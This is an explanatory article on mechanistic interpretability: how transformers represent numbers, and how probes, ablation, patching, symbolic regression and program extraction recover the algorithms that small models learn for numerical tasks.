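# Extracting algorithms from transformers on numerical tasks

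## How a transformer stores and combines numbers

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models now use it. Researchers also train much smaller transformers on numerical tasks, such as adding numbers, sorting a list or filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Such a model can answer every test question correctly without anyone knowing how, because training produces only a large collection of numbers, called weights. Algorithm extraction is the attempt to restate the model's computation as explicit steps that a person can read and a computer can run without the network.

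### Tokens, the residual stream and the layers

The model first splits its input into tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of one. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). In a numerical task, a token is usually a single number or digit. The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a learned vector of fixed length (512 entries in Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 paper). Attention alone ignores token order, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector to each embedding, computed from sines and cosines of the token's position.

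After the embedding step, the model keeps one vector per position, and each layer changes that vector only by adding to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, with no processing of its own. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

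Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. To update position *t*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *t* with the key at each available position, scales the results, and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. The queries and keys thus determine which positions information comes from, and what is added at *t* depends on the value and output matrices. In models that predict the next token, a causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier ones.

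In hard attention, a head puts all its weight on one position and copies the value from there. Moving a value between positions without changing it is called routing.

The other part of a layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which works on one position at a time and uses the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero (an operation called ReLU) and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention with fixed attention weights can only form weighted sums of the numbers it moves. The ReLU lets the MLP compute things that no weighted sum can, such as the larger of two numbers.

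With layer normalisation left out (a rescaling step that Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, also omit), one layer turns the residual stream x into x′ as follows:

```
x′ = x + Attn(x) + MLP(x + Attn(x))

Attn(x) at t = sum over heads and over positions s ≤ t of
               a(t,s) · x(s) · W_V · W_O
a(t,s)       = softmax over s of  (x(t)·W_Q) · (x(s)·W_K) / √d
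MLP(z)       = ReLU(z·W_1 + b_1) · W_2 + b_2
```

Here W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are a head's query, key, value and output matrices, and d is the dimension of its queries and keys. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into the model's output. A language model outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary, but a numerical model can output a single number.

Some recent language models do not fit this equation. A design called hyper-connections widens the residual stream and makes the connections between layers more varied, but it can make training unstable. *mHC* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) constrains those connections to restore stability. The language model in *Motif 3* (2026) uses a modified version of this constrained design, with four parallel streams and learned mixing between them. According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques implicitly assume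 a single stream and do not carry over directly.

### A transformer that adds neighbouring numbers

Suppose the task is to output the sum of the current and previous numbers at each position, yₜ = xₜ + xₜ₋₁. One attention head and an output layer can do this, with weights simple enough to choose by hand.

Let the residual stream have four entries. Entry 1 holds the number at that position. Entry 2 starts at zero and will receive a copy of the previous number. Entries 3 and 4 encode the position as a point on a circle, a quarter-turn further round at each step. A start marker with the number 0 sits in front of the input, so that the first number has something before it. On the input 4, 7, 2 the model computes:

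| Position | Token | Vector before the head | Vector after the head | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | ignored |
| 1 | 4 | (4, 0, 0, 1) | (4, 0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | (7, 0, −1, 0) | (7, 4, −1, 0) | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | (2, 0, 0, −1) | (2, 7, 0, −1) | 9 |

The head's key is the position point. Its query is the same point rotated back a quarter-turn, so it equals the previous position's key. At position 3, the dot products are therefore 1 with position 2, 0 with positions 1 and 3, and −1 with the start marker. If the query matrix multiplies these scores by 20, the softmax gives position 2 all but about four billionths of the weight. The value matrix picks out the 7 in entry 1 at position 2, and the output matrix writes it into entry 2 at position 3. The MLP's weights are all zero. The output layer has weights 1, 1, 0, 0, so it returns 2 + 7 = 9.

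(A quarter-turn code repeats after four positions, so a longer input needs smaller steps and a larger stretch. The circle itself is close to real practice: Vaswani and colleagues chose sines and cosines because a shift by a fixed number of positions is then a linear function of the code, which they expected would make relative positions easy to learn.)

An operand is a quantity that a step of the computation takes as input and whose value affects that step's result. The operands of the addition at position 3 are the current number, 2, and the previous number, 7. The operation is addition, and the output layer carries it out. The head only routes. Entries 3 and 4 determine where the head copies from, but the output layer gives them zero weight, so they are not operands of the addition even though they sit in the same vector. Someone who knew all this could throw the network away and keep five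 lines of code:

```
previous = 0
for current in [4, 7, 2]:
    y = current + previous
    print(y)
    previous = current
```

The model would use the MLP if the task were to output the larger of the two numbers. One ReLU unit is enough, since the maximum equals previous + ReLU(current − previous). If the current number is 7 and the previous one is 4, this gives 4 + 3 = 7. If the current number is 2 and the previous one is 7, it gives 7 + 0 = 7.

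Weights chosen by hand prove that the architecture can represent a function, but they give no evidence about what training would find. For this reason, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers, lists hand-coded and trained entries separately. One hand-coded entry, *TinyAdder*, uses 36 distinct parameters. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, trained a transformer on the neighbour sum, which they call sum_last2. They recovered the same division of labour as in the hand-chosen weights, with heads that copy the previous number and an output layer that adds. But their architecture, unlike an ordinary transformer, keeps every number in its own slot.

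### What changes in a trained model

Ordinary training does not tie the current number to entry 1. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having no privileged basis, which means that one can rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. If we rotate the first two entries in the example by 45 degrees, the embedding writes the current number along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and the head writes the previous number along (−0.71, 0.71). At position 3, the two entries then hold −3.54 and 6.36 instead of 2 and 7. The output weights rotate too, so the answer is still 9. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports something similar in a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step of the sequence to the next. After training on the same neighbour sum, the network's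 states formed a slanted and stretched grid that encoded two integers.

Layers also add their outputs to the same residual stream. In the example, the head writes the 7 to entry 2, which nothing else uses. If it instead added the 7 to the 2 already in entry 1, an output layer that read only entry 1 would still return 9. The addition would then happen in the residual stream itself, and no later layer would receive the two numbers separately. Friedman and colleagues point out that different heads may write to the same subspace of the stream, which makes it difficult to follow what passes from one component to another. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

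A feature here is a property of the input that the model represents as a direction, and the feature's value sets how far the vector extends in that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but a model can represent more than *n* features if it stores them in directions that overlap, which is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated this by training small ReLU networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

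Features stored in directions that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one also picks up about 31% of its neighbour's value. If the neighbour holds a 7, the reading is off by about 2.2. A nonlinear readout can remove much of this error when few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two on-or-off features share one number h = f₁ − f₂. Taking the positive part of h as f₁ and the negative part as f₂ fails only when both features are on. If each is on 5% of the time, independently of the other, this method recovers about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

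Rotation differs from superposition, although both make individual entries hard to interpret. After a 45-degree rotation, every entry depends on both numbers, but the two numbers' directions are still at right angles, and rotating back restores the original values exactly.

It is less clear how much superposition matters for numerical tasks. Zhang and colleagues name it as a main obstacle to extracting formulas from standard transformers. But in the toy models, superposition appeared when features were mostly absent, whereas both operands of the neighbour sum are present at almost every position. A small model trained only on that task would therefore probably represent them in separate directions. That reasoning does not cover a language model that does thousands of other things besides adding numbers, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results generalise to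 real networks.

### Probes, ablation, patching and symbolic regression

Researchers use several techniques to work back from such vectors to a program. One is the linear probe, a linear function fitted to a model's internal activations to test whether they contain a given quantity. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes on image classifiers and trained them separately from the model, so probing did not change it. In the hand-designed example, a probe on the vector after the head would recover the previous number perfectly. A probe would recover the position equally well, even though the addition does not use it.

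Ablation removes or blocks part of a model to see what depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces an activation with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They consider mean ablation slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning inside a network. In the example, zeroing the head's output changes the answers from 4, 11, 9 to 4, 7, 2. If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, mean ablation at position 3 replaces the 7 with 4.5 and gives 6.5. Zeroing entries 3 and 4 after the head has run changes nothing.

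Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one from another input and checks whether the output changes accordingly. When the example model runs on 4, 5, 2, the head's output at position 3 is 5. Inserting that value at the same place during a run on 4, 7, 2 changes the last answer from 9 to 7, as it should if that activation carries the previous number into the sum. Heimersheim and Nanda regard patching as more targeted than ablation, because the experimenter chooses which difference between the two inputs to trace and holds the rest fixed.

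Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits pairs of inputs and outputs. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely used tool that mutates and recombines candidate formulas. It balances their error against their complexity, which by default is the number of symbols in the formula. Given the current number, the previous number and the output at many positions, PySR should quickly return current + previous. But the user has to choose the input columns. With the two entries of the rotated model as inputs, the shortest formula that is right on every input multiplies the second entry by about 1.41. This formula has three symbols, like the sum, but contains neither the current number nor the previous one.

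## What counts as an extracted algorithm

Researchers use the word "algorithm" for fitted formulas, diagrams of attention heads, written explanations and runnable programs, which support quite different conclusions. Whether the formula that symbolic regression finds for the rotated model counts as that model's algorithm depends on which definition is used.

### One function, several algorithms

A function assigns an output to each input, and an algorithm is a method for computing that output. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) gives the example of quicksort and mergesort, which both sort a list but use different steps. A program is an algorithm written in a particular language.

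The parity of two bits x and y, also called their XOR, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal. One can look it up in a table with four rows, evaluate x + y − 2xy, or compute (x + y) mod 2, the remainder when x + y is divided by 2.

| x | y | x + y | xy | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

All three methods give the same answer for every pair of bits. Their results differ when x is 2 and y is 1, where the formula gives −1, the remainder is 1, and the table has no matching row. But a model whose only tokens are 0 and 1 cannot receive a 2, so we cannot tell from its answers which method it uses.

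Evidence from inside a model can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answers. For example, a model could compute the XOR of two bits, x and y, by reducing x + y modulo 2, by subtracting 2xy from x + y, or by looking up the answer. Suppose a researcher finds the activation that holds x + y and changes it from 1 to 2 while the model runs on 1 and 0. The answer becomes 0 if the model reduces the sum modulo 2, but 2 if it subtracts twice a product that it computed separately. A model that looks up the answer may have no such activation.

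Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to tell apart different algorithms for the same task, which was to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 models were at least 96% accurate, yet a measure based only on the similarity of their internal vectors separated the six algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another and 0.01 when compared with the counting algorithms.

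Sun and Toneva fixed each model's algorithm in advance, so their experiment tests the measure, not what training produces. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that ordinary training can also produce different algorithms for the same function, in this case modular addition. Internal evidence may also fail to identify a single algorithm. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025), more than one algorithm passed the usual causal tests in a single small XOR network.

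How finely to divide algorithms is partly a matter of convention. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise rule captures when two programs express the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, which has a version that replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller and another that subtracts the smaller number repeatedly. Starting from 10 and 4, the remainder version goes directly from 10 to 2, while the subtraction version passes through 6.

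Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, treats subtraction as one way of computing the remainder. A program that subtracts therefore implements both the subtraction version and the remainder version of the algorithm, while a program that finds remainders another way implements only the remainder version. A trained network can likewise have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail, so a researcher has to state which steps they claim the network performs.

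### Four kinds of product

A formula fitted only to a model's inputs and outputs can predict the model's outputs on similar inputs if it matches on held-out ones. It doesn't show what steps the model takes, because it would fit equally well if the model had memorised every answer. Symbolic regression reveals more about those steps when it is applied to the inputs and outputs of a single component inside the model, which is how Zhang and colleagues use it.

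A circuit is part of the model's computation graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLPs, and an edge means that one component reads what another wrote to the residual stream. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph that executes a specific task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser working definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance.

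To test a circuit, researchers often compare two contrasting inputs, such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table", and record how much the model's preference for a singular verb changes. They then repeat the comparison with every connection outside the circuit frozen at its value for one of the inputs. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) defines faithfulness in the standard way for this setting, as the circuit's change divided by the full model's change. A score near 1 shows that the circuit is enough to produce the contrast, but it doesn't show what the circuit computes. For example, the circuit for the neighbour sum consists of the embedding, one head and the output layer, and a model that subtracts the previous number instead of adding it could have the same circuit.

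Pseudocode supplies the missing operations in words. According to Michaud and colleagues, earlier interpretability work usually relied on manual inspection and stopped at this kind of description. For the neighbour sum, a researcher might write "fetch the previous number and add the current one". This is a hypothesis about the model's steps, only as well supported as the experiments behind it allow. It also leaves some details unspecified, such as what to add at the first position, where there is no previous number, so two people who turned it into code could disagree about the model's first output.

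An executable program derived from the model's internals has no such gaps. Anyone can run it on new inputs and count how often its output differs from the model's. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts such programs from small transformers. RASP is a small programming language whose instructions correspond to transformer components.

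*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) is a borderline case. Hayes and colleagues gave a language model a summary of where an attention head looks and asked it to write a Python function that predicts the pattern from the text alone. They could then replace the head's attention pattern with the function's output, which is impossible with a description in prose. But the function imitates the pattern and is not derived from the head's query and key matrices. The method also leaves the value matrices and the MLPs unchanged.

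With the best program for each head, the overlap between real and predicted patterns averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program had been written for a different head. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs did at least as much damage as setting their output to zero. If a model still works after a head is replaced, that is therefore weak evidence that the program is right, unless removing the head would have hurt performance.

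### Criteria for success

An extracted program should run without the network and give the same outputs, including its mistakes. If a model gets some sums wrong, a perfect adder is an unfaithful description of it. Huang and colleagues measure match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction, and count an extraction as successful at 90% or more. They chose that threshold by common sense, and it means a successful program can disagree with the model on up to one input in ten. Michaud and colleagues instead require 100% accuracy on the task itself. For them this is much the same as matching the model, because they kept only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly.

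Agreement on intermediate values is a stricter requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state it in terms of interventions in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. Groups of activations must map to the algorithm's variables, and changing the activations must have the same effect as making the corresponding change to the variables.

One example is an algorithm that takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if the checks agree. In the network, one pair of hidden units holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when x₁ = x₂. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the checks give 0 and 1, so the output is 0. Replacing that pair's values with those from a run on 1, 1, 1, 1 changes the first check to 1, so the network's output must also change to 1 if the network implements the algorithm.

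The mapping must not do the computing itself. Geiger and colleagues also describe a system that stores only the first check and the final answer. Comparing those two values recovers the second check, so a suitable mapping makes this system match the same algorithm exactly. Early philosophical accounts of computation had a similar problem. They required only some mapping between physical and computational states, and critics argued that this made it trivial for a system to implement a computation.

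Algebraic simplification can also make the steps of extracted code differ from the network's. Zhang and colleagues extracted code for the parity of two bits and simplified it to x + y − 2xy. In the original code, the multiplication step returns about 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61. This equals −0.01 for two zeros, −1.47 for unequal bits and 0.63 for two ones, whereas xy is 0, 0 and 1. The output layer then adds small multiples of the bits to make up the difference. The simplified formula gives the correct parity, but the multiplication step does not compute its product, xy.

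The remaining criteria are that the program should cover inputs of every length and be much shorter than the weights. A lookup table often fails both, even if it runs without the network and reproduces every output. A table for the parity of n bits needs 2ⁿ rows. For 20 bits that is over a million rows, and the table doesn't cover 21-bit inputs. A table for adding two ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰ rows, while *TinyAdder* adds them with 36 parameters. A lookup table also has no intermediate values to compare with the model's.

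A table for a single step, applied repeatedly, does much better. The table for adding binary numbers column by column needs only eight rows, one for each combination of two bits and a carry, and works for numbers of any length. Michaud and colleagues produce single-step tables and then derive formulas from them. Their formula for the new carry, which is 1 when the three bits sum to more than 1, is easier to read than the eight rows but covers no more inputs.

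The other extreme is a complete record of the network's own arithmetic. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that this record is always available and even amounts to a formal proof of the output, but is neither concise nor illuminating. An exact program can also be very long. Huang and colleagues' exact translation of one model that finds the most frequent character in a string has 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to 3.

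Seiller defines brevity formally. A program of size n has a succinct algorithm if it implements one of size at most f(n), where f is a chosen function that grows more slowly than n. The share of programs that meet this condition tends to zero as n grows, because there are far fewer short descriptions than long programs. Seiller concludes that we should not expect a network with generic weights to have a succinct algorithm. Trained weights are not generic, however. Training selects them to perform a task, and many tasks in this field have short solutions.

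### Circuits, programs and the inputs they cover

Huang and colleagues argue that circuits usually hold only for particular input templates and lengths, while programs apply to the whole input space. For example, to copy a string in which no token repeats, the model has to find the current token in the original string at each step and output the one after it. That token could be at any position, so a circuit that connects positions needs edges from all of them and grows with the length of the string. A program needs one instruction, which selects the position whose preceding token equals the current token and copies from there.

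This argument works best against circuits that have a separate node for each position. According to Haklay and colleagues, existing discovery methods instead treat a component as equally relevant at every position. A circuit without positions can run on inputs of any length, but it doesn't show which positions the information comes from. Haklay and colleagues propose dividing each input into spans that play similar roles across examples, so that inputs of different lengths can share a circuit that distinguishes positions.

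Sentence templates may be a bigger obstacle. Wu and colleagues looked for a subject–verb agreement circuit in GPT-2 small for each sentence separately. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, and the two groups shared almost no edges. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

But circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five language models, varying only how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, but the edges specific to one frequency band also helped on the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Low overlap, which is Wu and colleagues' main evidence, therefore cannot establish by itself that the model works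 differently on each template. This does not refute their conclusion, since they varied the wording and not the frequency of the tokens.

A short program can be extracted only if the model implements one. Huang and colleagues recovered short programs from most of the models that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, and from none of the models that failed on longer inputs. They suggest that the failing models rely on heuristics that no short program captures. When they required the program to match the model only at the training lengths, they recovered programs from some of the failing models but not others.

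Failing to find a program is weaker evidence than finding one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss a short program, for instance if a linear function cannot replace the model's layer normalisation, although they think this is uncommon. A model with no short program in their version of RASP might also have one in a language with different basic operations. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program because its training data is so varied, but that it might contain short programs for individual tasks.

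## Why the operands are hard to identify

A formula search can only combine the quantities it is given, so it can miss a short program that the model implements. With the right quantities, the search is usually the easy part. Michaud and colleagues first translated the hidden states of their recurrent networks into integers or bits, and they say that only symbolic regression remained after that. Zhang and colleagues extract a whole program in anywhere from a few minutes to several tens of minutes from their transformer, which keeps every number in its own slot. They call finding the variables that serve as operands "a critical challenge".

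### How the search grows

The formula x + y − xy gives the OR of two bits (1 if at least one of them is 1) using three operations. A formula with three operations, each of which is +, −, × or ÷, has four places for inputs and five possible bracketings, so v candidate inputs allow 5 × 4³ × v⁴ formulas, many of them equivalent.

| Candidate inputs | Possible pairs | Possible sets of four | Three-operation formulas |
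|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none | 5,120 |
| 10 | 45 | 210 | 3.2 million |
| 100 | 4,950 | 3.9 million | 32 billion |
| 512 | 130,816 | 2.8 billion | 22 trillion |

PySR searches the same space, though it does not try every formula. Limiting each formula to at most two of the 512 candidate inputs leaves about 670 million combinations of a pair and a formula, roughly 33,000 times fewer than 22 trillion.

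The limit on inputs has to suit the step, though. Zhang and colleagues varied how many inputs each small MLP in their transformer could read. For addition modulo 3, the root-mean-square error was 0.065 with one input, 0.0003 with two and 0.003 with four. For the parity of three bits, it was 0.47 with two inputs, barely better than always answering one half, 0.000003 with three and 0.002 with four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher errors with four inputs to the larger search space.

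In an ordinary transformer, the individual entries of the residual stream need not correspond to any quantity, and the directions that might correspond to one form a continuum rather than a list of 512 candidates. There are also many vectors to search. A one-layer model that processes ten tokens has 30 if we inspect the stream before attention, between attention and the MLP, and after the MLP.

### Location, encoding and role

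To identify an operand, a researcher has to establish whether the step reads the quantity, at which position and layer it does so, and how the model encodes the quantity. The encoding includes the direction or set of directions that represents the quantity. It also includes the number format, because a model may represent the same number as one magnitude or as several digits. Méloux and colleagues similarly divide an explanation into the algorithm and an account of how and where the network embeds it.

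Operands are hard to locate because the same number often exists in several places. In the hand-designed model for the neighbour sum, the previous number starts at position 2, and the head copies it to position 3. Overwriting the original after that changes the answer at position 2 but not the one at position 3, which uses the copy.

Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the residual stream until some layer deletes it. Deeper models can therefore hold many more copies, and a probe may recover a number many layers after the last step that reads it. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear parts of the stream. If later layers write something else there, the same direction holds different quantities at different depths.

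### Two numbers in one vector

Even with the location and encoding settled, the role can remain unclear. Suppose that a model stores a number a along the direction (1, 0) and a number b along (0.6, 0.8):

```
h = a·(1, 0) + b·(0.6, 0.8)
```

If a = 3 and b = 5, then h = (6, 4). The two storage directions overlap, so the numbers interfere with each other. Shi and colleagues call the wanted part of a linear readout the signal and the unwanted part cross-talk. The dot products between the readout direction and the two storage directions determine both.

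| Readout direction | Weight on a | Weight on b | Result for h = (6, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 6 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1 | 6.8 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Linear probes fitted to predict a and b would find (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), which remove the cross-talk and recover 3 and 5 exactly. A module that reads along (1, 0.5) receives only 8. If we raise a by 1 and lower b by 1, h becomes (6.4, 3.2) and the probes return 4 and 4, but the module still receives 8. The module's operand is therefore a + b, even though probes can decode a and b separately.

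We could also count the reading weights as part of the module and say that it takes a and b and begins by adding them. We described the output layer of the hand-designed model this way. Under either description, the module's output can depend on a and b only through their sum. It could return the square of the sum, but not the product of a and b or the larger of the two.

An operand can look unnecessary because of how the test inputs were chosen. If b equals a + 2 in every test input, then 2a + 2 predicts what the module receives as well as a + b does. Changing a while holding b fixed would show which formula is correct.

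A real MLP reads along many directions. If a second neuron in the module read along (0, 1.25), the module would receive both b and the sum and could use both. An MLP's neurons together usually read something from every direction, so the reading weights alone are rarely enough to rule out a quantity as an operand. But a quantity that is read may not affect the result. For example, a ReLU neuron that subtracts 10 from the sum returns zero whether the sum is 8 or 9.

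Probes can also decode quantities that a network did not learn to represent. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that a linear probe can read the AND of any two input features from suitable random one-layer networks when few features are active at once. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) could decode the intermediate results of a digit-extraction formula from a trained transformer, although those results did not travel along the route they tested.

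### The choice of basis

The 45-degree rotation of the neighbour-sum model left its answers unchanged. Without layer normalisation, the same is true of any invertible change of basis. Let A be an invertible matrix, and replace every residual stream vector x with x·A. To compensate, multiply each matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding, by A on the right, and each matrix that reads from it by the inverse of A on the left:

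```
x′ = x·A        W_write′ = W_write·A        W_read′ = A⁻¹·W_read

x′·W_read′ = x·A·A⁻¹·W_read = x·W_read
```

Every module receives exactly what it received before, so the model computes the same function. In the example with a and b, A can turn the vector into the two numbers themselves, or into their sum and difference:

| Basis | Vector | Reading weights | Module receives |
|---|---|---|---|
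| Original | (6, 4) | (1, 0.5) | 8 |
| a and b | (3, 5) | (1, 1) | 8 |
| a + b and a − b | (8, −2) | (1, 0) | 8 |

Michaud and colleagues attribute the random look of trained weights to this kind of freedom, since the random starting weights leave the network in an arbitrary one of its many equivalent forms. A formula search over the raw entries therefore starts from arbitrary inputs. However, what one component passes to another is not arbitrary, because A cancels out of the product W_write·W_read, which Elhage and colleagues call the virtual weights between the two components.

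Layer normalisation complicates this argument because most transformers rescale the stream before a layer reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, divides by the root mean square of the entries and applies the gains. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that with LayerNorm, an arbitrary invertible change of basis no longer preserves the computation. RMSNorm causes a similar problem in the example above. The root mean square of (6, 4) is 5.10 and that of (3, 5) is 4.12, so with all gains equal to 1 the module would receive 1.57 in one basis and 1.94 in the other.

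Rotations and reflections preserve the root mean square, so they still work. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, show that this also holds for LayerNorm if its centring and gains are moved into the neighbouring weight matrices. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that if the gains stay where they are, RMSNorm models generally allow only reordering the entries and flipping their signs. LayerNorm models then allow only reordering and flipping all the signs together. In seven pretrained transformers, permitted changes altered the output scores by little more than 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by more than 100.

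Even with this smaller freedom, the entries may not be operands, because a model with a fixed set of axes can still store b along (0.6, 0.8). Normalisation also makes the module's input depend on more than the sum. When a and b change from 3 and 5 to 4 and 4, the sum stays the same but the length of the vector changes, so the module receives 1.58 instead of 1.57. The effect should be smaller in a vector with hundreds of entries, but in principle everything in the stream slightly affects every step that reads from it.

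### Magnitudes, digits and angles

So far each number has been a magnitude, meaning that its value sets how far the vector extends in one direction. A model could also store the digits separately, or represent the number as angles on circles. On a circle with period 10, each unit is a tenth of a turn, so the angle gives the last digit. The format determines what the operands of an addition are, as 47 + 38 shows:

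| Format | 47 | 38 | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 47 | 38 | 47 + 38 = 85 |
| Digits | 4 and 7 | 3 and 8 | 7 + 8 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1; 4 + 3 + 1 = 8 |
| Angle, period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540°, the same as 180°, which stands for 5 |
| Angle, period 100 | 169.2° | 136.8° | 306°, which stands for 85 |

If the model adds digit by digit, one operand is the carry, which doesn't appear in the input. If each digit is a separate token, the operands also start out at different positions. If the model represents numbers as angles, it typically stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which takes two dimensions. The cosine of the summed angle is cos α cos β − sin α sin β, which has four operands and two multiplications. A researcher who gave the search only 47 and 38 as operands would be looking for an addition, but this step multiplies cosines and sines.

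A network may represent magnitudes on a logarithmic scale, in which case adding two encoded values multiplies the numbers they stand for. We therefore can't identify the operation until we know the encoding. Bits pose a similar problem because we don't know which hidden states represent which bit values. If the hidden states form four clusters, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four possible pairs of bits, and with three bits there are 40,320. Michaud and colleagues try every assignment and keep the one that gives the shortest program.

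Studies of language models report different formats for numbers. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports mainly logarithmic magnitudes, whereas *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) recover integers with probes built from sines and cosines. These findings can all be true, because one vector can hold a magnitude in one direction and angles in others. The result also depends on which formats a study tests. In *Weber's Law*, a test for periodic patterns was to be run only if the magnitude formulas fitted poorly, and they never did. Finding a periodic pattern is not conclusive either, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a strong pattern does not guarantee that the number's remainder can be read out.

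### How much superposition matters

Zhang and colleagues designed their transformer to rule out superposition, and extraction works on most of their tasks. But the design also fixes the basis and uses learned read matrices to select a few inputs for each module, so we can't tell from their results how much of the difficulty came from superposition.

In the example with a and b, we could recover both numbers despite the overlap, because linear readouts can always separate two distinct directions in two dimensions. This can fail when there are more quantities than dimensions. If the model also stores a number c along (0, 1), then (6, 4) could mean a = 3, b = 5 and c = 0, or a = 6, b = 0 and c = 4. No readout can distinguish these cases without further information about which values occur. The module that reads along (1, 0.5) receives 8 in both cases, so we can measure its input even when we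 can't recover a, b and c.

Recent experiments suggest that training does not always lead a network to compute in superposition. Shi and colleagues review three of them, in which a network with 50 ReLU neurons must return the positive part of each of 100 numbers, most of them zero. Braun and colleagues (2025) found that the network beat a baseline that handles 50 numbers perfectly and drops the rest, and they concluded that it computed more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended mixing of the numbers in the training target, and found that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

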